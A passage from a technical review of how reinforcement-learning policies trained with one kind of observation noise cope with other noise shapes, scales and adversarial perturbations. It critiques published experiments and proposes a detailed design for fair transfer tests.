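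In *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, Khraishi and Okhrati (2023) tested the opposite change, adding noise in training and removing it in the test, to get better policies for clean conditions. Their observation noise included Gaussian and uniform errors, random rescaling, zeros in place of some coordinates, and blends with the previous observation. They also tried adding noise to rewards and ending episodes early at random. Each kind of noise affected between 1% and 100% of the steps or episodes. They trained with three algorithms on five robotics tasks.

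Khraishi and Okhrati report large gains. With soft actor-critic on Humanoid, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the average return from 4,072 to 5,464. But this is the best result from at least 90 settings (at least 15 versions of the noise, each at six rates). Even if none of the settings had any effect, the best of 90 independent averages would typically be about 2.5 standard errors above the true average. The baseline's standard error is about 860, so chance alone could produce an apparent gain of about 2,100 points, more than the reported gain of 1,392.

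Uniform errors of at most 0.001, added to half of the observations, improved one algorithm, TD3, in all five tasks, by 5.6% on average. This result is harder to attribute to chance because it held across tasks, although it is again selected from many settings. Such tiny errors probably don't teach a policy to tolerate noise hundreds of times larger. Khraishi and Okhrati suggest that noise makes the training data more varied, which could help even when the test has no noise. Large errors had the opposite effect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 failed with TD3 at every rate, even when it affected only one step in a hundred.

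### Changing the shape

Among these methods, the closest to a test of noise shape comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded data. The Diffusion Model-Based Predictor (DMBP) does not change the policy but tries to remove noise from the observations before the policy receives them. Training a diffusion model involves adding Gaussian noise to clean data in small steps and teaching a network to reverse those steps. DMBP's model has therefore been trained on Gaussian noise, even though its original training data are clean.

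*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes DMBP as robust to Gaussian noise of several sizes, uniform noise and two attacks. One attack picks the error that changes the action most, and the other picks the error that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. This is limited evidence of broad transfer because the user has to set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each scale and type of noise. For its own comparison, the paper tries a range of values in the test environment and reports the best results, but a deployed system can't be tuned this way for unfamiliar noise.

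DMBP alone also worked poorly when an unknown offset in the readings shifted the centre of the noise, because it relies on knowing the true starting state. The method in the 2025 paper first estimates the offset with a forecasting model and subtracts it, then uses DMBP to remove the rest of the noise.

Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers on one kind of distortion and tested them on others. The networks beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on, but did very poorly on different ones. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, or vice versa.

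Rusak and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They trained networks with Gaussian noise and tested them on ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions, including three kinds of noise as well as blur, fog and compression. Well-tuned Gaussian training improved the average score enough to match the best earlier methods.

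Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Rusak and colleagues tuned the strength of the noise and left half of the training images clean, so the network could not specialise entirely in noisy images. They also measured success differently, using an average over 15 corruptions, which can rise because of large gains on a few. Gaussian noise is one of the 15. A network can also do better on new noise than an unprotected network but far worse than one trained on that noise, so one experimenter may report a gain and another a failure to generalise.

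Later work suggests that protection depends mainly on how similar the training distortions are to the test corruptions. In *On Interaction between Data Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Image Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie measured this similarity using the features that a network extracts from the distorted training images and the corrupted test images. Training helped most with corruptions that were close by this measure. When they built a new benchmark from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, methods that had done well on ImageNet-C lost much of their advantage.

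For a policy that reads a few sensor values, Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise of equal variance are probably much more similar to one another than salt-and-pepper noise is to uniform noise. All three add an error to every reading but preserve some information about the true value, whereas salt-and-pepper noise resembles a sensor that sometimes fails completely. The classification results are therefore more reason to worry about sensor failures than about a switch from Gaussian to Laplace errors.

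### Errors over an episode, and memory

A classifier labels each image separately, so one mistake doesn't affect the next image, but an agent's mistake can end the episode. Even a small increase in the chance of a disastrous error at each step adds up over many steps, as in the cliff example.

However, most wrong actions are not disastrous, and an agent can often correct them at the next step. Training with noise gives the agent practice at this by taking it into states it would otherwise seldom visit, such as a pole leaning well to one side. Knowing how to recover from such states helps whatever shape of noise led there. This is a reason to expect more transfer between noise shapes in reinforcement learning than in image classification, though this needs testing.

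*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests trained teams, with their policies held fixed, under Gaussian noise, a gradient-based attack and a learned attack, each applied either to every agent or, at twice the size, to just one. It then starts a new episode from the state the team reached under the corruption. The score in this new episode, which the study calls resilience, measures how well the team recovers from a bad position. Comparing resilience between clean-trained and noise-trained teams would show whether recovery explains the benefit of noise training.

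Memory gives the agent another way to cope, by combining readings from different times. Suppose a cart's position drifts randomly by 1 cm per step (one standard deviation) and its sensor has independent errors of 10 cm. The best linear estimate changes at each step according to

new estimate = old estimate + 0.095 × (reading − old estimate).

In the long run, the estimate's error is 3.1 cm, less than a third of the sensor's. Because the rule is linear, a policy that learned it under one shape of noise would benefit just as much from it under another shape with the same variance.

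The same rule gives almost no lasting protection against a constant error. If the sensor suddenly starts reading 10 cm too far left and stays that way, 92% of that error appears in the estimate after 25 steps. Memory can help with a constant error only if the agent has another source of information, such as a known starting position or a second sensor.

Rodić tested policies with memory, using a small recurrent network. The table gives the recurrent policy's average return minus the ordinary policy's. Neither policy had trained on noise.

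| Standard deviation of the test noise | CartPole | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −229 | not given |
| 0.1 | −248 | −4.9 |
| 0.2 | −259 | −6.3 |
| 0.3 | −63 | +2.1 |
| 0.4 | +121 | +4.2 |
| 0.5 | +132 | +3.6 |

On CartPole, the recurrent policy's return was mediocre at every noise level, at roughly 270 on clean observations and 290 under the strongest noise. It trained without noise, so its training did not reward averaging its readings. It may have learned less in its 100,000 training steps and therefore responded less to its observations. That could explain why memory seems to hurt under mild noise and help under strong noise.

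The thesis also scores each policy by dividing its average return across the noise levels by its return without noise. The recurrent policy scored highest on CartPole, although its average return across those levels was about 99 points lower than the ordinary policy's. A policy that ignored its sensors would get a perfect score of 1, however badly it performed.

An agent that trains on noise has a reason to average it, so the more relevant comparison is between noise training with and without memory. On the motorway, the policy that combined noise training with memory did only slightly better than the one with noise training alone. Rodić concludes that memory adds little once the policy has trained on noise. Rodić also writes in the conclusion that noise training alone had the best normalised score in both tasks, but in the results memory alone scored best on CartPole and the combination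 scored best on the motorway. A network that had trained for longer might have made more use of its memory, so these results don't settle how much memory can add.

### From random noise to an adversary

An adversary can defeat averaging by choosing errors that don't cancel. Suppose a cart's true position varies around the centre line with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and each of its sensors has an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 10 cm. With d sensors, the best linear estimate of the position is

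estimate = d/(d + 1) × the average of the readings.

With one sensor, the policy learns to halve the reading. Random errors then move the estimate by 5 cm (one standard deviation), and so does an adversary that shifts the reading by 10 cm. With 100 sensors, the average reading is accurate, so the policy learns to multiply it by 0.99. Random errors then move the estimate by only 1 cm, but an adversary that shifts every reading by 10 cm moves the estimate by 9.9 cm.

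The extra sensors make the policy five times better at resisting random noise but half as good at resisting the adversary. Training on random noise helps against an adversary when it makes the policy respond less to its observations overall. It doesn't help when the policy learns to rely on random errors cancelling out, and a policy with many sensors or a long memory has plenty of opportunity to do that.

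Random noise can give a guarantee against an adversary if the program also adds it during deployment. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this for classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their classifier makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each and takes a vote. Suppose the winning answer has a probability p above one half. No adversarial error with a Euclidean length below

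σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.99, the limit is 2.33σ. Training on the same noise makes p larger and so extends the guarantee.

The limit applies to the error's total length, so the change it allows in each coordinate shrinks as an adversary alters more of them. If all 111 of Ant's coordinates change equally, it allows only 0.22σ in each. The limit also covers only one decision, but an adversary in reinforcement learning can attack at every step and lead the agent into a state where no action is safe. An ordinary noise-trained policy has no such guarantee, because it acts on each observation once, without added noise or a vote.

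Experiments that compare random noise with an adversary often leave out noise-trained policies. *Robust Gymnasium* tests PPO on Ant under uniform errors between 0.2 and 0.8, and under errors in the same range chosen by a large language model, which is prompted to disturb the observation when the reward has just risen. The chosen errors did more damage, but this doesn't show how a noise-trained policy would fare against them. The uniform errors are also far from the usual kind because they are mostly a constant shift, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

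In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) motivate their method partly by the concern that real noise may not be Gaussian. Their agents fly over sensors on the ground, collect data and then travel to their destinations. The method trains them with a learned adversary instead of random noise, and penalises changes in their actions when the adversary corrupts their observations by up to 0.05 per coordinate. The team tested each of five trained models 100 times. The table gives completion times, so lower is better.

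| Test corruption | Largest error | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.08 ± 0.85 | 18.15 ± 0.75 |
| Uniform | 0.025 | 18.22 ± 1.28 | 18.17 ± 0.84 |
| Uniform | 0.05 | 18.68 ± 1.97 | 18.33 ± 2.23 |
| Adversary | 0.025 | 19.33 ± 1.76 | 18.51 ± 0.65 |
| Adversary | 0.05 | 19.76 ± 2.85 | 18.84 ± 1.12 |

The penalty helps more against the adversary than under uniform noise. At an error of 0.05, it shortens the mission by 0.92 time units against the adversary and by 0.35 under uniform noise. If the spreads describe differences between the five models, even the larger reduction is less than one standard error. Without the penalty, uniform noise of up to 0.05 lengthened the mission by only 3%, so any hardening could help only a little. The adversary may also have been fairly weak, because it searched for the noise that changed the action most rather than the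 noise that lengthened the mission most.

Zhou and colleagues' randomised adversary lies between random noise and a worst case. One part chooses harmful actions for the agents and is rewarded both for lowering the team's score and for being unpredictable. The other part generates observations that push the agents towards those actions. Comparing it with random noise of the same size would show how much of the resulting robustness comes from varying the errors and how much from targeting them to cause harm.

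### Which pairs have been tested?

The table lists training noise by row and test noise by column. It covers only training without an adversary, so it leaves out the transfer test by He and colleagues. "None found" marks a pair for which no good experiment turned up, though work not discussed here may include one. For example, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes Gaussian-trained policies that could fill the missing entry for training on Gaussian noise and testing against an adversary.

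| Training noise | No noise | Gaussian | Uniform | Laplace | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary case | Gu and colleagues; You and colleagues; Rodić | Zhang and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | none found | Zhang and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
| Gaussian | Khraishi and Okhrati; Rodić | Rodić (scale changed) | none found | none found | none found |
| Gaussian, inside DMBP's diffusion model | none found | tested, with steps set for the noise | tested, with steps set for the noise | none found | tested, with steps set for the noise |
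| Uniform | Khraishi and Okhrati | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| Laplace | none found | none found | none found | none found | none found |

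## How should a transfer test be designed?

To fill the gaps in that table, tests should change one known property of the noise at a time. Existing tests often change several, as when He and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with Laplace noise of twice the variance. A test also needs control policies, because a hardened policy may score well under new noise for reasons other than the hardening.

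### Changing one property at a time

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step of reinforcement learning into five parts that may differ between training and deployment: the starting state, the observations, the mechanism that produces the policy's actions, the environment's response and the reward. In published benchmarks and in their own grid-world experiments, the ranking of methods depended on which part changed. They therefore want researchers who claim robustness to specify which change they mean. In a test of observation noise, the other four parts should stay the same for every policy. Exploration noise is easy to overlook, but it adds errors to the actions if it stays on during the test.

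Suppose the training noise is Gaussian and independent over time, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tester can change only the distribution's shape by using uniform noise with a half-width of 1.732 or Laplace noise with a scale of 0.707, since both have the same variance as the training noise.

A tester who varies the noise scale needs a range from harmless noise to noise that makes the policy almost fail, and that range differs between tasks. *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained policies with Gaussian noise on three small control tasks. A variance of 0.02 often left returns near the noise-free level, while a variance of 1 or 2 caused large drops. Acrobot was much less sensitive than the other two tasks.

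The units also need care. *Robust Gymnasium* calls the second parameter of its Gaussian noise the variance in one place and the standard deviation in another. If that parameter is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 if the parameter is the variance, and 0.1 if it is the standard deviation.

Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, tested the scale and centre of the noise separately. They trained a robot hand to fit two objects together, such as the parts of a syringe, using noisy estimates of where the objects were. The training noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 cm on each axis. Performance stayed above 60% in both tasks when the standard deviation rose to 3 cm. But when they added a constant offset to the Gaussian noise in the syringe task, performance under the larger offsets fell below that of a policy that never used the position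 estimates.

The effect of an offset may depend on its direction, so the tester should pick the direction at random for each episode. If the offset were the same in every episode, a specialist could learn to subtract it, and the transfer gap would mostly measure the benefit of that subtraction.

Dependence over time is harder to isolate. One common method mixes each new draw zₜ with the previous error:

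xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·zₜ.

This keeps the variance at 1, but it changes the shape of the distribution unless the draws are Gaussian, because each error becomes a weighted sum of many draws. With ρ = 0.9, Laplace draws produce errors with a kurtosis of 3.3, close to the Gaussian value of 3. A better rule is to keep the previous error with probability ρ and otherwise draw a new one. Every error then has the original distribution, and errors k steps apart have a correlation of ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.9, the average error over 25 steps has a standard deviation of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for independent errors.

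### Equal variance, equal maximum or equal damage

A tester could match two kinds of noise by giving them the same variance, the same maximum error, or the same effect on a reference policy. This choice can change which of two policies looks better.

Suppose a bold agent earns 1 per step but falls off a cliff when an error exceeds 2 in either direction. A cautious agent earns 0.6 per step and falls when an error exceeds 3. As in the earlier cliff example, a fall ends all reward and γ = 0.95. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the bold agent's return is 10.2 and the cautious agent's is 11.4.

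The table matches uniform and Laplace noise to this Gaussian noise in three ways, including by maximum error and by damage. Matching by maximum error limits errors to 3, so any larger Laplace error is set to 3. Matching by damage scales each type of noise so that the bold agent's return is 10.2.

| Matching rule | Uniform half-width | Bold / cautious | Laplace scale | Bold / cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
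| Equal variance | 1.73 | 20 / 12 | 0.71 | 8.9 / 9.3 |
| Equal maximum | 3 | 1.8 / 12 | 0.71, limited to 3 | 8.9 / 12 |
| Equal damage to the bold agent | 2.10 | 10.2 / 12 | 0.65 | 10.2 / 10.0 |

Under uniform noise, the bold agent wins easily at equal variance but loses badly at equal maximum. Under Laplace noise, it wins only at equal damage, by a narrow margin.

For a test of shape, equal variance is the best default because variance accounts for most of the effect of small errors. An equal maximum makes sense when comparing random noise with an adversary with a budget, though uniform noise then has a much larger variance than the other two shapes. Equal damage is useful for kinds of noise with no common scale, such as Gaussian errors and missing readings. Its result depends on the reference policy, which ideally shouldn't be one of the policies being compared. In the table, the reference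 is the bold agent, which is also being compared, so its scores are equal by construction.

The choice of rule matters less if the tester measures returns at many scales and plots return against scale for each noise shape, because readers can then apply whichever rule they prefer. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which tested 32 attacks of five types on image classifiers, also recommends using a wide range of sizes. It found that training against one type of attack sometimes made a classifier less robust to another.

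### Clipping

Programs often limit the size of errors, either by clipping them, which replaces any error beyond the limit with the limit itself, or by redrawing until the error falls within the limit. Either method can leave noises that had matching variances with different ones. The table shows the variance that remains after limiting noise with an initial variance of 1.

| Treatment | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
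|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at ±1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Redraw beyond ±1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Clip at ±2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Redraw beyond ±2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

Clipping at ±1 also moves 42% of uniform errors, 32% of Gaussian errors and 24% of Laplace errors exactly to the limit. It also weakens any shift an adversary adds by setting the centre of the errors. If the adversary shifts Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1 by 0.5, clipping the total at ±1 reduces the average error from 0.5 to 0.33.

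*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* cuts off its random noise at ±1, which removes 23% of the noise's variance if the scale setting of 0.5 is the standard deviation and the program redraws values outside that range.

When noise is clipped, the tester should match variances after clipping. If the limit is 1, Laplace noise with a scale of 0.96 and uniform noise with a half-width of 1.38 both have the same variance as a standard Gaussian after clipping. Some environments also clip the observation itself to a legal range, so the noise that reaches the policy depends on the state. It is safest to record the errors in the observations the policy receives and report their standard deviation.

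### Control policies

Every policy should also take the test with clean observations, which shows whether a lead under noise existed without it. Besides the hardened policy, the test needs these controls:

- An unhardened policy shows whether hardening helped at all.
- A policy trained on plain random noise of the same scale shows whether the adversary or penalty added anything to ordinary noise training.
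- A specialist for each test format provides the transfer gap.
- A policy that ignores the noisy readings, like the one Pei and colleagues used, shows how well an agent can do without them.

It is rare but valuable to compare the hardened policy with one that doesn't receive the noisy readings at all. A hardened policy may score well under heavy noise because it has learned to rely on other information, such as the joint angles of the robot hand. If it scores no better than the policy without the noisy readings, it has gained nothing from them.

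A transfer test needs to define "the same scale" when the training noise includes an adversary. He et al. combined Gaussian noise of variance 1 with a shift of up to 0.5, so the mean squared error in a coordinate could reach 1.25. Comparing their policy with one trained on plain Gaussian noise of variance 1 shows the effect of adding the adversary. A second comparison, with a policy trained on plain noise of variance 1.25, tests whether the adversary helped only by making the noise larger.

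All policies should have the same network, training time and tuning effort. If a hardened policy beats the specialist, the tester should improve the specialist's training before interpreting the gap.

A model trained for one perturbation scale may also perform poorly at another. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) compared image classifiers trained for one attack budget with a network that can be set to different budgets. The single-budget classifiers degraded substantially when the test budget differed from the training budget.

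### Adversaries of known strength

For the worst-case score, the tester should train new adversaries against each policy from several random starts, with equal training time. The tester should then rerun the strongest one against that policy in new episodes, because the results used to select it will overstate its damage. If five adversaries are equally strong, the lowest of their five measured returns will typically be about 1.2 standard errors too low.

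The tester should also use several frozen adversaries, trained against different policies so that they target different weak points, and report each pairing separately.

Earlier checkpoints provide weaker adversaries, but the number of training steps is a poor guide to how weak they are. A better measure is the damage to a reference policy R:

strength of checkpoint k = [J(R, clean) − J(R, k)] / [J(R, clean) − J(R, final)].

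The tester could then choose checkpoints with strengths near 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A checkpoint may still be stronger or weaker against another policy, but other researchers would know what the test involved. The tester could also weaken an adversary by letting it act less often. In *Robust Gymnasium*, attacks on Ant every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500 steps.

### A ratio that hides the result

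A badly chosen score can make even a sound experiment misleading. Li (2020), in *Search for Robust Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, trained CartPole policies at four levels of Gaussian noise and tested each policy at all four, so the noise varied in scale but not in shape. Each policy computed a weighted sum of the four readings, using learned weights, and moved the cart left or right according to the sign. Combining three search algorithms, three random seeds, four noise levels and four versions of the reward produced 144 policies.

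Li's robustness ratio is the return under the test noise divided by the return under the training noise. The first results table gives its average over algorithms and seeds:

| Training noise | Tested at 0 | Tested at 0.25 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 2.36 | 2.14 | 1.71 | 1 |

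The ratios in the lower rows are larger because their denominators are smaller. For a policy trained at level 1, the denominator is its own low return at that level, so its ratio is above 1 on any easier test. Li instead takes the larger ratios as evidence that training with noise makes policies more robust.

Dividing each row by its first entry removes this effect. At the highest test noise, the ratio is 0.42 in every row. At level 0.5 it is 0.72 or 0.73, and at level 0.25 it is between 0.87 and 0.91. All four groups of policies therefore lost about the same share of their clean return, almost as if training noise had no effect. These ratios can't show whether one group earned more than another at every level, because a common factor cancels out.

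Li's second table covers only the genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the weights of earlier policies. It divides every return by that of a policy trained and tested without noise. The row labels contain a misprint, but the rows appear to be the same four test levels. At the highest level, the score rises from 0.36 after clean training to 0.61 after training at level 1. Every group scores 1 on clean observations, so training with noise helped this algorithm without lowering its clean performance. The average over all three algorithms shows no such gain, so the benefit may be particular to the genetic algorithm. Three seeds are too few to say much about the size of the benefit.

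*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) divides each policy's reward under observation noise by the same policy's clean reward. Like Rodić's normalised score, this ratio favours policies that perform equally poorly with and without noise. Reporting the raw returns is better. If tasks need a common scale, the tester can divide every policy's returns on a task by the same number, such as the clean return of the unhardened policy.

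### Training runs and test episodes

Chance enters a transfer test in training and again in testing. With n training runs and m test episodes for each, the variance of the average return is

σ²(runs)/n + σ²(episodes)/(nm).

More test episodes reduce only the second term, so the 400 episodes that He and colleagues ran can't compensate for having a single trained team per task.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two methods at the 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly 15.7·(σ/d)² training runs per method, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. In cooperative communication, RMAAC's σ was about 1.7. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 12 runs per method, and a 1-point difference about 45. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains such calculations and warns that they can be inaccurate when the data violate the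 test's assumptions. That may happen here if a few training runs fail completely.

*CRAX* (2026) trained several methods 20 times on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean return with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and narrowed only slowly after that. *Position* (2024) instead measured how often bootstrap intervals miss the true value, and recommends at least 100 runs per method and task. The findings are compatible because a narrow interval can still miss the true value. On two of the *CRAX* tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar returns.

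The bootstrap draws many samples with replacement from the observed runs and uses the spread of their averages to form an interval. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of language-model agents, resamples the training runs first and then the test items within each run. This is the right order because episodes from one policy all depend on how its training run happened to turn out. But the study has only three runs per method, and it describes the coverage of its intervals as approximate.

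If two methods are equally good and a tester has three paired differences between them, each with negligible error from the episodes, all three differences will have the same sign by chance one time in four. Every bootstrap average then has that sign too, so the nominal 95% interval excludes zero. The false-positive rate is therefore 25% instead of 5%.

In a transfer test, all policies should face the same starting states and random draws. This pairing can reduce the number of runs required. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends it and keeps the agent's randomness separate from the environment's. If paired results each have variance σ² and their correlation is r, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance relative to uncorrelated results. The tester can also pair noise of different shapes by drawing one number between 0 and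 1 and taking the error at that quantile of each distribution. Uniform and Gaussian errors paired this way have a correlation of 0.98.

The pairing will weaken once the policies reach different states. Testing the same trained policy under two kinds of noise is more reliable, because much of the random variation from training cancels out of the difference between the two results.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) is a good example of how to set up training runs. It trained every variant 50 times, with matching seeds, and computed intervals from the 50 differences. The tester should also decide in advance which checkpoint to test, because for some of the paper's variants, a run's return typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points across late checkpoints.

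An average can hide rare severe failures, so the tester should also report a lower quantile, such as the return that 5% of episodes fall below. With 400 episodes, this estimate depends on about 20 of them, and its 95% interval runs from roughly the 12th-lowest return to the 29th-lowest. For safety-critical tasks, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting tail measures such as conditional value at risk, which is the average of the losses at or beyond a chosen quantile. The tester should also report the share of training runs that produced a usable policy. Even if all 20 runs succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is 84% to 100%.

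Some kinds of noise must not be used during tuning. If a researcher tries 20 penalty weights and keeps the one that does best under Laplace noise, the chosen policy is partly fitted to that noise. The researcher could instead tune on Gaussian noise and clean observations, and save Laplace noise and persistent errors for the final test. Each specialist policy needs to be tuned on its own kind of noise, with different seeds from those in the final test.

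### The test by He and colleagues, redesigned

A new version of the test by He and colleagues could keep the same three tasks and 250,000 training steps. All teams should run in one program that has switches for the adversary and the noise, and a critic that receives the true state. RMAAC would then differ from the controls only in the switch settings. In predator-prey, every method should train only the predators, against the same saved prey.

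| Team | Corruption in training |
|---|---|
| Unhardened | none |
| Plain noise | Gaussian, variance 1 |
| Larger plain noise | Gaussian, variance 1.25 |
| Adversary only | learned shift of up to 0.5 |
| Hardened (RMAAC) | learned shift of up to 0.5, plus Gaussian with variance 1 |
| Uniform specialist | uniform, variance 1 |
| Laplace specialist | Laplace, variance 1 |
| Scale specialist | Gaussian, variance 2 |
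| Offset specialist | Gaussian, variance 1, plus a shift of 0.5 whose signs change between episodes |
| Persistence specialist | Gaussian, variance 1, each error kept with probability 0.9 |
| Blind | all readings replaced by zeros |

The plain-noise team is also the specialist for fixed Gaussian noise. Training each of the 11 teams 20 times on each of the three tasks takes 660 runs.

The core of the test is a grid with three shapes, three scales and three centres:

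- The shapes are Gaussian, uniform and Laplace.
- The standard deviations are 0.29, 1 and 1.41. The original uniform noise had the smallest of these and the original Laplace noise the largest.
- The centre is either the true state or a shift from one of two frozen adversaries. One adversary trained against an unhardened team and the other alongside a hardened team, and neither team takes part in the comparison.

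These 27 conditions include three of the four original formats. Four more bring the total to 31: clean observations, an adversary checkpoint with a strength near 0.5, the random offset and the persistent errors. Each trained team plays 400 episodes in all 31 conditions. The first five teams in the table also face newly trained adversaries, with three random starts for each of their 300 trained copies, which adds 900 adversary runs. The experiment takes about 600 million environment steps. If that is too much compute, it is better to drop conditions than to reduce the number of training runs.

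| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Did hardening help under Laplace noise? | hardened minus unhardened, Laplace with standard deviation 1 and no adversary |
| Did the adversary contribute? | hardened minus each plain-noise team, same condition |
| How much protection is missing? | Laplace specialist minus hardened, same condition |
| Is the change of shape to blame? | that gap, minus the gap between the plain-noise and hardened teams under Gaussian noise |
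| Did the larger variance affect the original Laplace result? | hardened minus unhardened, steered Laplace at 1.41 and at 1 |
| Why did RMAAC's lead disappear in cooperative navigation? | plain noise minus hardened, and plain noise minus unhardened, fixed Gaussian |
| Does the protection cover persistent errors? | persistence specialist minus hardened |
| Does it hold against a new adversary? | hardened minus unhardened, each against its own new adversary |

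With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so the tester should choose the main comparisons in advance, perhaps five per task. If no real differences existed and the 15 tests were independent, at least one would appear significant at the 5% level in 54% of experiments. Requiring a level of 0.33% for each test keeps that risk below 5%. At that level, 20 runs per team would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2 points in cooperative communication. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 82 runs per team.

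## What can a passed or failed transfer test show?

Most transfer-test results have several plausible explanations, and one extra run can often rule some of them out. A test also covers only the noise formats it includes. Claims about untested formats need a certificate, which is a proof that, for every corruption in a stated set, the return stays above some level or the actions stay the same.

In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) compared three kinds of policy on HalfCheetah, and their results show several common patterns. They trained policies without hardening, with the penalty on changes of action, and against a learned adversary, using four random seeds for each. The table gives average discounted returns with γ = 0.99. The number beside each corruption is the largest error allowed in any coordinate.

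| Test | Unhardened | Penalised | Adversary-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean observations | 421.5 | 349.4 | 345.7 |
| Uniform noise, 0.10 | 382.9 | 350.6 | 345.2 |
| Uniform noise, 0.20 | 321.8 | 348.5 | 328.3 |
| Learned attack, 0.05 | 338.3 | 348.8 | 313.1 |
| Learned attack, 0.10 | 168.0 | 348.0 | 243.7 |
| Learned attack, 0.20 | 22.3 | 337.8 | 86.6 |

### Winning under every format

A hardened policy that outperforms an unhardened one under every noise format may resist noise, or it may just be better at the task, as RMAAC seemed to be in predator-prey. To tell which, the tester can save checkpoints throughout training, pick a hardened and an unhardened one with equal clean returns, and compare them under noise. Any lead the hardened policy still has is due to resistance.

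A policy whose return hardly changes with the noise may be ignoring its observations. The penalised policy in the table, for example, loses only 3% of its return under the strongest attack. A simple check is to give the policy readings recorded in another episode. These look normal but contain no information about the current state, so the return should fall sharply unless the policy ignores its observations. Larger errors can also show whether a policy uses them. On Hopper, a penalised policy's total reward per episode fell from 3203 to 1198 when Chen and colleagues attacked it with errors fitted to its weak points, so that policy clearly used its observations.

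### Winning only against an adversary

At an error size of 0.10, the penalised policy does better than the unhardened one under attack but worse under uniform noise. As with RMAAC in cooperative navigation, either the protection works only against adversaries or the random noise was too mild for protection to matter.

The tester can increase the random noise until it lowers the unhardened policy's return as much as the adversary did. In the table, uniform noise of 0.20 lowers that policy's return by about 100 points, slightly more than the learned attack does at 0.05. The penalised policy leads under both, by 27 points and 10 points. This suggests that the benefit of hardening depends more on how much damage the noise does than on whether an adversary chooses it. But the returns have spreads of about 40 and each method had only four training runs, so chance could explain both leads.

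### Ranking first with little return left

Under the strongest attack, the adversary-trained policy has almost four times the return of the unhardened one, but it has lost 75% of its own clean return. Comparing it with a specialist would show whether any policy could have done better. Here the penalised policy can serve as that comparison, and it did do better, keeping a return of 337.8 under the same budget. The adversary-trained policy therefore performed poorly even though it beat the unhardened one.

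### Failing only under heavy tails

A policy that copes with Gaussian and uniform noise but fails under Laplace noise may be vulnerable to rare large errors. If the tester matched the distributions' scale parameters instead of their variances, Laplace noise's larger variance may have caused the failure.

With matched variances, the tester can clip the Laplace errors at three standard deviations. This changes only 1.4% of the errors but removes 7.5% of the variance, which scaling all the errors up by 4% after clipping restores. If the return recovers, the rare large errors caused the drop.

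Those errors could do harm by causing an irreversible mistake, as in the cliff example, or by producing readings that never occurred in training. The tester can distinguish these causes by comparing large errors that keep the reading within its usual range with equally large errors that push it outside that range. If only the out-of-range errors do harm, limiting readings to their usual range may be enough to fix this.

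### Losing on clean observations

If a hardened policy does worse than an unhardened one on clean observations, the next step is to test it under its own training noise. A low score there too suggests that the policy needs more training or that the training noise was too strong. A high score suggests that it relies on the corruption, like the cart that always adds 0.3 m to its reading. If its scores on clean and noisy observations are similar and reasonably good, the policy may have learned to act cautiously.

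*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* gives an example of such caution. An agent reads a machine's wear on a scale from 0 to 10 and decides when to repair it. An early repair costs 2, and a repair after the wear reaches 9 costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once the wear passes a threshold. Training that penalises risk lowers the threshold, and the paper argues that the agent then makes the same decision more often when its reading is wrong. The price is more frequent repairs, even with a perfect sensor. (The printed formula for wear never lets the machine reach 9, which would make it free never to repair anything, so the experiment presumably used a different rule.)

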